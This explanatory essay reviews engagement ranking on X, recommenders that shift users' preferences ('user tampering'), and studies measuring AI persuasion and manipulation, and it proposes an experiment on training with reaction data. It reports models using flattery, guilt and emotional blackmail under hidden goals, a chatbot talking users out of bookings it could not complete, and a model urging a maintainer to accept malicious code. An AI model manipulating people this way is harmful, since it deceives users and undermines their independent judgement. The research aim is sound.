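X ranks posts by a weighted sum of the reactions it predicts from each viewer. Suppose a simpler platform counts only three actions, with a weight of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −200 for a report. It might score the two posts about the bus lane like this for one viewer:

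| Post | Like | Reply | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They're stealing our high street" | 6% | 3% | 0.05% | 0.06 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.26 |
| Shop takings from the next town | 8% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 0.08 + 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.14 |

The angry post ranks first, although the viewer is less likely to like it and five times as likely to report it. If the platform cut the weight of a reply to 2, the angry post would score 0.02 and the other about 0.08, so the order would reverse even though the predictions stayed the same. The posts a feed promotes therefore depend on the weights the company chooses as well as on how people react.

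X left its real weights out of the code that Bekavac and Mayer examined, but it published them in August 2026 and has changed some of them since. In the table, the August weights for friendly actions come from *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026), which summarises a Business Insider report. The December weights come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model.

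| Action | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Sending it in a private message | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Liking | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Reporting | −234 | −234 |

In August, a reply had a weight of 5 and a repost a weight of 1. In 2023, a reply apparently counted as much as 27 retweets, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

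*A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August code, explains that the weights apply to the predicted chance that this viewer will take an action, not to how many people have already taken it. Some users were therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to have any influence. With the August weights, a 4% chance of a like adds 0.02 to the score, and so does a 0.1% chance that the viewer will copy the link.

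The formula also gives 0.004 points for each second that X expects someone to spend on a post, so an expected 30 seconds adds the same amount as a 24% chance of a like. In its analysis of the 2023 code, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University warned against rewarding passive attention, because people can't help staring at some posts they would never choose to share.

X then adjusts the total score. In the August version, a post from an account the viewer didn't follow kept 75% of its score, and the second post from the same author kept 62.5%. X could also move one little-seen post by a small account up to around fifteenth place. That gives X data on posts that its predictions would otherwise have ranked too low to be seen, so its engagement records should depend slightly less on those predictions.

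People who post on X have learned to exploit its ranking formula, for example by asking for replies. X now labels posts that solicit replies, shares or clicks, and its description of one label reads, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." Mick couldn't confirm that the rule is active, because the last switch isn't in the public code. Human writers are reward hacking here, much as a headline model did when it learned to use the word "shocking".

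### Choosing messages and writing them

X describes Phoenix, the model that makes its predictions, as a "Grok-based transformer", meaning it uses the same kind of neural network as the company's chatbot. This is probably one of the largest efforts to train such a network on engagement data. But the description doesn't suggest that anything Phoenix learns goes back into the chatbot.

Errors in a recommender's predictions should do more damage when those predictions are used to train a language model than when they are used to rank a feed. A recommender can promote only posts that already exist. If its predictions overrate posts full of capital letters, a language model trained on those predictions can write any number of such posts, with more capitals than any human has tried.

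A recommender can show each user different posts, many times a day and for years. It also affects what people write, because they want to reach an audience.

Findings about which messages get reactions should carry over fairly well to language models, since a reward for replies favours the same sort of text whoever writes it. Findings about the difference between what people react to and what they say they want should carry over too. Findings about opinions are harder to transfer, because a feed shows short posts by many authors, few of whom address the reader personally, whereas a chatbot can spend a quarter of an hour answering one person's objections.

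### What engagement ranking selects

Two studies linked emotion to sharing. Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman (2012) found that New York Times articles that evoked awe, anger or anxiety were more likely to make the newspaper's most-emailed list, while sad ones were less likely to. This suggests that arousing feelings encourage sharing more than subdued ones do. William Brady and colleagues (2017) studied tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and found that tweets got about 20% more retweets for each additional word that was both moral and emotional.

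Attempts to replicate the Twitter result have had mixed success, and the result is only a correlation. Emotional tweets may get more retweets because people who enjoy moral outrage follow the accounts that post them.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared two feeds for the same person. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one.

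The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
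| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see political tweets like this | −0.18 |

The ranking algorithm amplified expressed anger more than any other emotion, and the difference reached 0.75 among political tweets. Readers reported feeling more of all four emotions after seeing the ranked tweets. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, on the theory that people return to a platform that cheers them up. The results were similar when GPT-4 judged the tweets in place of the readers.

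The last two rows matter most for training a model on engagement. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Yet they only slightly preferred its tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those they would have seen without ranking. A political post can evidently get attention from people who would rather not have seen it. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a newer study that also found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest.

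Milli and colleagues built a feed from people's stated preferences, using the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in the ranked feed. A language model trained on stated preferences might write more calmly than one trained on likes, but still tell readers what they want to hear about their opponents.

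A variation that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the attacks without making the feed more one-sided. Both versions chose from only about 20 tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform choosing from millions of posts might get better results.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also gave their views of the opposing side immediately after reading each tweet, so the study doesn't show whether the change lasted.

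### Do feeds change opinions?

In the best-known experiments on lasting effects, a team of academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. As Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) explain in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, people used the platforms less and saw substantially different political content, but the team detected no effect on their political attitudes. The team also detected no effect on polarization, which includes how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Related experiments that hid reshared posts, or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, didn't change people's attitudes either.

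The simplest reading is that a ranked feed can win more engagement without influencing political opinions much. The experiments were large and ran during a bitter campaign, when we might expect feeds to have a large effect.

The result has other possible readings. Milli and colleagues point out that an experiment like this can't capture how ranking changes what everyone else posts. People with a chronological feed still read posts by users who had learned what the algorithm rewards. The ranked feed might also have had its effect years earlier, in ways that switching it off doesn't undo.

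Gauthier and colleagues tested this last possibility on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. They paid American users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter of them had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who kept their old one.

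| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Found the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Didn't view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. Partisanship and polarization didn't change in either case, as in the Meta experiments.

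The content of the feeds may explain these findings. The ranked feed had 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer posts by news organisations than the chronological feed. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. Those who switched away from it kept following the accounts they had already found, so they still saw many of the same posts.

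This is a plausible explanation for why the Meta experiments found nothing, but it isn't certain. People who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The group was also fairly small (1,206 people), and the 95% range for the combined effect runs from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations.

It's also unclear whether the shift was related to engagement. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, but X's owner, Elon Musk, could have favoured conservative posts for other reasons. However, the feed also leaned right before he bought the platform. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with about two million Twitter users, in which the ranked feed amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones. The experiment didn't find that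 the feed amplified politicians from extreme groups.

In either case, the effect was small compared with that of a persuasive chatbot. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.12 standard deviations is 3 points, whereas the political chatbots moved people by about 10 points in one conversation. But the chatbots argued for a position, and researchers measured their effect immediately, on the issue discussed in the conversation. The feed's effect covers several subjects and a period of weeks. It also seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, so the feed may have strengthened existing leanings more than it persuaded opponents.

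Reranking the posts most likely to affect polarization can change it. In an experiment published in 2025, a browser extension moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. Over ten days of the 2024 presidential campaign, the reranking changed how warmly people felt towards the other party by about two points out of 100. The researchers selected posts for hostility, so the result doesn't show what selecting them for likes would do.

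Leaving a platform altogether may also have an effect. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the result did not meet the threshold for statistical significance the researchers had set in advance.

### When changing the user pays

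A recommender that tries to maximise engagement over months can cater to people's existing tastes, but it could also do well by changing them to ones that are easier to satisfy.

Suppose a video app can show Ana cooking videos or angry political clips. There is always a 60% chance that she will watch a cooking video it shows her. Her chance of watching a political clip starts at 40%, but each one the app shows her raises it by 10 percentage points, up to 90%.

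A recommender that considers only the next video will always show her cooking. Over ten videos, it can expect 6 views. One that plans ahead can do better by showing her nothing but politics:

0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + (5 × 0.9) = 7.5 views

Political videos get fewer total views than the alternative over the first three videos (1.5 against 1.8), the same number after five, and more from then on. Without being told to make Ana angrier, the system only has to learn by trial and error that people who have seen a lot of political clips watch more of them.

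In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) use the term "user tampering" for a recommender changing users' preferences in ways that increase its later rewards. They used causal diagrams to show how this can happen, then simulated a simple media recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action. The recommender learned to make recommendations that shifted the simulated users' preferences. Evans and Kasirzadeh also argue that remedies for similar problems in other AI systems won't work for user tampering.

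People's tastes change all the time, often for the better. Someone who learns to enjoy opera has not been harmed by whoever recommended it. To identify a bad change, we need something to compare it with.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2022) trained one simulated recommender purely for engagement and another with a penalty for pushing users' preferences away from two baselines. The baselines were the preferences users started with and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The table shows how well each recommender's choices satisfied different versions of the users' preferences when the researchers had full access to the simulated users.

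| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender looked excellent when judged by users' changed preferences but useless when judged by their original ones. Ana's case is milder but similar. By her original tastes, ten political clips are worth only 4 views, compared with 6 for the cooking videos. The penalty reduced the recommender's apparent success by about 30%, so a company that judged the recommender only by current engagement would probably reject the penalty.

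Neither baseline is obviously right. Under the first, every change of taste counts as a loss, including Ana's discovery of opera. Under the second, a random feed counts as neutral, although random posts can change people too.

Outside simulation, evidence supports parts of this theory but not all of it. On X, switching on the ranked feed increased engagement, changed whom people followed, and shifted some of their opinions. That doesn't show that the algorithm had learned to change people because doing so increased later engagement. The published formula scores a viewer's likely reactions to one post at a time. It has no separate term for what that viewer will do next month, although it does give points for a new follow, which has a lasting effect on what the viewer sees.

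Companies can create the same incentive without a recommender that plans ahead. Milli and colleagues note that platforms use randomised tests to find ranking algorithms that keep people coming back. If one set of weights makes users angrier and more loyal, the company may keep it without knowing why it worked. Some recommenders do use reinforcement learning, which can reward planning ahead. Google researchers described one for YouTube in 2018.

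Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many of them were already looking for such material. Many people had thought that YouTube's recommendations were leading viewers step by step to extreme videos, which would be something like user tampering. The studies don't rule out smaller shifts in what viewers like, but they show how easy it is to mistake a taste that viewers already had for one that the system created.

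The theory could apply to chatbots more directly than to feeds, because a chatbot can influence someone's preferences within a single conversation. A chatbot trained on simulated users' approval has already talked some of those users out of bookings it couldn't complete. A company could test whether real systems learn to change people by training one version for immediate reactions and another for engagement over several months, assigning users to them at random, and asking about their tastes and opinions before and after. If the long-term version changed people more, and in directions that made them easier to engage, that would be good evidence of user tampering.

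## What this means for tests of manipulation risk

If a company added several million likes and replies to a model's training data, few existing tests could show whether the model had become better at influencing people. The tests differ mainly in what they measure, and those that are cheap to run usually measure something other than whether people changed their minds.

### What the tests count

The cheapest tests use a model instead of people to judge persuasiveness. PersuasionBench, for example, would probably show a gain from training on reaction data, but the gain might only reflect mistakes that the model being tested and the model judging it had both learned from the same likes.

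In other tests, people rate how persuasive a text seems. OpenAI built one from Reddit's Change My View forum. Its models wrote replies to real posts, and people rated these alongside human replies. A model's score was the chance that its reply would get a higher rating than a human's. A reply could score well without changing anyone's opinion. By early 2025, replies from OpenAI's best models were rated above most of the human replies, which left little room to detect an improvement. And if a company had trained a model on the forum's upvotes, a higher score might only mean that the raters liked the same style as the forum's users.

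Tests of belief change ask for people's opinions before and after a model tries to persuade them, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their political experiments. With enough participants, such tests could detect a gain from training on reaction data. But they count a ten-point shift the same whether the model used good evidence or lies, so they need a separate check on accuracy. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had models argue for or against conspiracy theories that 3,996 Americans were unsure about. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. People who heard the case for a conspiracy theory also rated the model as more informative, and trusted AI more, than people who heard the case against. A company that looked only at user satisfaction would have preferred the version that misled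 people.

Some researchers measure what people do, such as signing petitions or donating money. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 233 people made financial and emotional decisions, such as what to buy and how to resolve a conflict. A gain in persuasiveness from training on reaction data might appear in tests like these before it appears in tests of opinion, because likes and clicks are also actions.

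The last approach is to look for manipulative tactics in what the model writes. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examined the tactics the AI accounts used in the discontinued Reddit experiment. Most tests of this kind, including the CogManip benchmark, use simulated users instead of real ones.

| What the test counts | Example | Could it detect a gain from reaction data? |
|---|---|---|
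| A model's judgement | PersuasionBench | Yes, but the gain might not be real |
| Rated persuasiveness | OpenAI's ChangeMyView test | Only in how convincing the text seems |
| Belief change | Political conversations, by Hackenburg and colleagues | Yes, with thousands of people |
| Money or action | Choosing an e-book, by Salvi and colleagues | Yes, for the action tested |
| Manipulative tactics | CogManip | Only in how the model behaves |

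### Manipulation in simulated conversations

Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, tested 13 models in 1,000 invented situations, which included asking for emotional support, shopping and planning a career. Each test went like this:

1. GPT-4o played a user with a personality, psychological weaknesses and a problem.
2. The model being tested played an AI assistant with a hidden instruction that set its main objective.
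3. They talked for four turns. The model wrote down its thoughts before each reply, and the user saw only the reply.
4. GPT-4o then acted as the judge. It read the thoughts as well as the replies and scored each of 15 manipulative tactics from 0 to 10. It also rated how well the user had kept their independent judgement.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 out of 150 points for manipulation, clearly more than the other nine models. They were also four of the top five models on a public leaderboard of general ability. The fifth, GPT-5.4, scored lower on manipulation, so a capable model isn't necessarily manipulative.

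One of the most common tactics was a form of flattery, which we would expect training on approval to encourage. None of the 13,000 conversations contained a flat denial of the facts.

Across models and types of situation, the manipulation score had a correlation of −0.89 with the simulated user's independence. GPT-4o played the user, scored the tactics and rated the user's resistance, so the correlation may mostly reflect how GPT-4o represents manipulation rather than how manipulation affects people.

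Running CogManip before and after training a model on reaction data would be inexpensive, and a jump in flattery or emotional blackmail would be a useful warning. The company would have to keep the hidden instructions the same for both runs, because Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2's tactics changed a lot in response to both harmful and benign instructions. Only tests with human participants can show whether the tactics work on people.

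### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Their nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health. They measured efficacy (how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour) separately from propensity (how often the model used manipulative tactics).

Each participant went through four steps:

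1. They gave a starting view from 0 to 100. It was their support for a policy, how they would divide a hypothetical sum between a safe and a risky fund, or which of two food supplements they preferred.
2. About a third of them read information cards that favoured one side. Another third chatted with a model that had a secret goal but instructions not to deceive them. The rest chatted with a model that had a secret goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
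3. They gave their view again.
4. They could then act on it by signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser, and by giving up or risking part of a bonus payment.

The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, as the researchers explained to everyone at the end.

The researchers counted a belief as "flipped" if the person started on the side opposite the model's goal and crossed the midpoint. They counted it as "strengthened" if the person started neutral or on the model's side and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. The table gives the percentage of people with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts.

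| Outcome | Cards | Model with a secret goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
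| Finance: invested bonus money | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: belief flipped | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The model had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health. Part of the reason may be that the health cards, which quoted reviews from a supposed focus group, changed people's views more often than the finance cards did. Participants also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive about health, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards. Since every group received one-sided information, the table shows what a conversation adds beyond the effect of biased written material.

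Results also varied by country on every outcome. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference. Indian participants were more willing to commit to an action on policy and health, even though their beliefs were strengthened less often. A company that tested its model only on Americans could badly misjudge the model's effect in other countries.

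To measure how often the model used manipulative tactics, the researchers had another model check every reply in the policy experiments for eight of them, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a secret goal. Yet the two versions had similar effects on people's views of the policies and on whether they signed or donated.

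Among real people, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief and behaviour. Speaking ill of other groups and casting doubt on sources such as the media were associated with larger changes in belief. But in CogManip, emotional blackmail was the tactic most strongly associated with simulated users giving in. Real people may resent guilt trips that GPT-4o goes along with when it simulates a user. Alternatively, Gemini may have resorted to guilt because people were already resisting.

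These results are weaker evidence than they might seem that manipulative tactics don't work. Each group in the policy experiments had just over 500 people whose beliefs could flip, so a test would usually miss a difference of less than about nine percentage points. In health, the instruction to manipulate did raise the flip rate, from 41% to 55%, but the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations. The two versions also had different instructions about deception, so they differed in more than tactics.

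Counting tactics is also hard. The judge model's labels matched experts' labels about 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched ordinary raters' labels only 57% of the time on difficult ones.

The team repeated the count with simulated participants and found tactics in 64.5% and 22.3% of replies, more than twice the rates with real people. The researchers think the simulated participants probably behaved differently from real ones. CogManip may overstate how often models manipulate real users for the same reason.

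### Do laboratory results hold outside?

Participants in these studies are paid to talk to a chatbot about a subject the researchers chose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third group also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

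Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, stealth persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation had an effect of 21. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, stealth persuasion moved people by less than 1 point and the open conversation moved them by 9, which is close to what the large British experiments found.

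The small average combines how often the subject came up with how much the arguments moved people when it did. If it came up for only one user in ten, and each of them moved as much as people in the open conversation, the average would be 0.036. Stealth persuasion may therefore be rare but effective, or common but weak. For an election, only the average matters, but the distinction matters for a user who often asks about the subject. It also matters for engagement training, because a chatbot that had learned that political arguments keep people talking might raise the subject itself.

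Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, we would have noticed by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. Some campaigns also used chatbots to text voters, and one reported that only 1.7% replied. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

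The election result is weak evidence because polling errors of four points have many causes, and a half-point gain from AI ads could easily go undetected in an error that size. The result also concerns AI-generated ads, not conversations, and in the British experiments conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message. The evidence on influence operations covers only those that OpenAI caught, which used models from 2024 or earlier.

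The text messages are more informative. The campaign had trouble getting people to reply, but Tadepalli reports that 10% to 20% of those who did kept talking to the chatbot for an hour or more, several times longer than the typical conversation in the experiments with expert persuaders.

Simon similarly argues that it is harder to get people's attention than to win an argument. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which is a useful but fairly modest saving for a campaign. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, adds that anyone persuaded in one direction will probably also hear from the other side, especially during an election.

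If attention is the bottleneck, engagement data could matter more for persuasion than its effect on arguments suggests. For a campaign that contacts a large number of people,

average effect = share who take part × effect on those who do.

If 1.7% of voters reply and the conversation moves them by 10 points, the average effect across all voters is 0.17 points. Doubling the reply rate would raise this average as much as doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness, assuming the extra people are equally open to persuasion. Likes and clicks may predict fairly well which messages get a reply, even though they are poor predictors of what changes minds.

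*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), takes the risk more seriously than Tadepalli does. It draws on dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants and describes an incident in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Influence over one person in the right position wouldn't show up in any election result. But AISI acknowledges that such examples don't show how effective AI influence is, and it has also cautioned that people may not choose to have conversations as long as the ones in its experiments.

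Short tests could miss some effects and exaggerate others. Hackenburg and colleagues report that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained one month after a conversation. Other effects may build up with repeated use. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes AISI studies in which people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less, a result that a company would count as a success if it measured only how often people came back.

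### How developers and the law treat the risk

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets tests and safeguards for severe harms. It said it would handle persuasion through other measures, including its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own equivalent, the Frontier Safety Framework. Its threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Akbulut and colleagues developed their experiments from the tests that DeepMind reported when it released Gemini 3 Pro.

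OpenAI's decision is easier to defend if attention limits what persuasive models can do in practice. But a company that measures persuasion with every release has earlier results to compare against if a change in training makes a model more manipulative.

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues explain. The Act's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. The code also defines manipulation mainly by its outcomes. A model that had learned from data on likes to write slightly angrier posts, and shifted each reader's opinion by one point, probably wouldn't meet that standard.

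Akbulut and colleagues think tests should look at the model's tactics as well as the harm it causes. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to find out whether a model is capable of it, but they can read what the model writes before anyone uses it. Small effects on individuals could also add up to a large effect on society.

Article 50 of the Act has required some kinds of transparency about AI since August 2026. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, which finished days before the rules took effect. A chatbot argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign, and telling people that it was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a similar warning made no detectable difference when a model argued against conspiracy theories, although the margin of error allows for a reduction of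 up to six points.

A warning about persuasive intent is less useful when the persuasion is unintended. If a general-purpose chatbot has learned persuasive habits from engagement data, its developer may not know there is anything to disclose.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could find out fairly directly whether reaction data makes a model more persuasive. They would take one base model and one collection of posts, and train three copies:

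- **True labels:** each post comes with the reactions it actually got.
- **Shuffled labels:** each post comes with the reactions to another post from the same account and month.
- **No labels:** the model sees only the posts.

The comparison between true and shuffled labels matters most. Both copies would train on the same words and numbers, so any consistent difference would have to come from the link between a message and how people responded to it. Shuffling within an account keeps the first copy from gaining an advantage just by learning which accounts are famous. Comparing the third copy with the original model would show the effect of the posts themselves. That effect could matter, since Llama's reasoning score in the "brain rot" experiment fell somewhat even after training on the control posts, which were longer and less popular.

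Each copy would then write posts and hold conversations about the same issues. The researchers would prompt the two labelled copies for text that gets a strong reaction. People would be randomly assigned to a copy and give their opinions on the issues before reading its posts or talking with it, immediately afterwards and a month later. The researchers would also record likes or clicks, check the copies' factual claims and count their manipulative tactics.

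If the copy trained on true labels won more likes than the other copies but did not change opinions more, the training would have made it more popular but not more persuasive. If it also changed opinions more, the researchers could check whether it had made more claims, made more false claims or used different tactics. A fourth copy, trained on measured belief change, would show how much less persuasive a model is when it is trained on likes as a proxy.

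Two copies trained on the same data can differ by chance, for instance because the posts came in a different order. The researchers would therefore need to train several copies of each kind, which is expensive with large models.

### How many people it would take

The experiment should be able to detect a difference of about one point out of 100, roughly the gain from a scorer half as good as the reward model in the British experiments. The number of people needed for each version of the model is about

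n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² × (1 − ρ²) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, σ is the standard deviation of people's final opinions, and ρ is the correlation between their starting and final opinions. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

*Just the Facts* reports an 11.62-point fall in conspiracy belief as 0.57 standard deviations, which implies a σ of about 20 points, a reasonable figure to use here. Opinions on political issues may vary more, so the table also includes 25 points.

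| Standard deviation | People per version, ignoring starting opinions | People per version, if ρ is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 6,300 | 2,300 |
| 25 points | 9,800 | 3,500 |

Asking participants for their opinions at the start cuts the number of people needed by almost two-thirds. Testing the three copies and the original model would then take about 9,000 to 14,000 people, roughly as many as DeepMind's study and far fewer than the 76,977 in the British experiments. If each participant cost £4, the study would cost £36,000 to £56,000, plus the cost of training the models. Detecting a difference of half a point would take four times as many people.

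The researchers would also need many different posts. Suppose the posts' true effects on belief have a standard deviation of two points. With 100 posts from each copy, chance differences in which posts the copies wrote would add a standard error of 0.28 points to the difference between the copies, however many people read each post. With 1,000 posts from each, it would add 0.09 points. This is less of a problem for conversations, because each one is different.

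Tests that measure clicks need larger samples because most people don't click. Detecting an increase like AdLlama's, from 3.1% to 3.3%, would take about 120,000 views for each version, even if every view were independent. But views are much cheaper than conversations, and a social platform has plenty of them.

### Testing in practice

A developer could compare the versions of a model from just before and just after it added the reaction data, rather than repeat the whole experiment for every model. It could run an automated test such as CogManip first, but a good score wouldn't justify skipping the test with people, because a model can become more persuasive without using more manipulative tactics.

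These tests would cause delays. The transparency experiment took six days with 1,500 people, and at that rate comparing two versions with 3,500 people each would take four weeks. Developers also change many things at once, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, and can't test each change separately. It would be more practical to reserve these tests for larger changes, especially a new reward based on users' reactions.

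Anyone can download an open model and train it further on public likes, so testing only the released version would miss any persuasiveness this training adds. Before releasing a model, its developer could also fine-tune a copy on reaction data and test it, or have an organisation such as AISI do this.

Such training may remove the original model's safeguards. Costello and colleagues found that telling models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Someone running their own copy of an open model can delete the instruction and train the model not to refuse.

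One objection to testing fine-tuned copies is that it means building a more persuasive model on purpose. The testers could keep the model and its training data private, as AISI did with most of the transcripts from its experiments, but others would still learn from a published result that the method works. A reassuring result might also become outdated if someone later found a better way to train on the same data.

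Developers could also disclose what kind of reaction data they use, whether it served as a filter, a tag, a comparison or a reward, and the results of any tests before and after. A simple yes or no wouldn't be very informative. GPT-2's filter for Reddit links and Meta's reward for heart emojis would both count as a yes, although the second is much more likely to change how a model treats people.

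Some developers would object that disclosing their use of engagement and emotional reaction data would reveal trade secrets, as xAI has argued about its training data generally. Reporting confidentially to a regulator would address most of that concern, but outside researchers then couldn't check the claims. A demanding disclosure rule is also hard to justify before anyone knows how much difference the data makes. Adding a few lines to the documents developers already publish with their models would take little work and would help researchers decide which models to test first.
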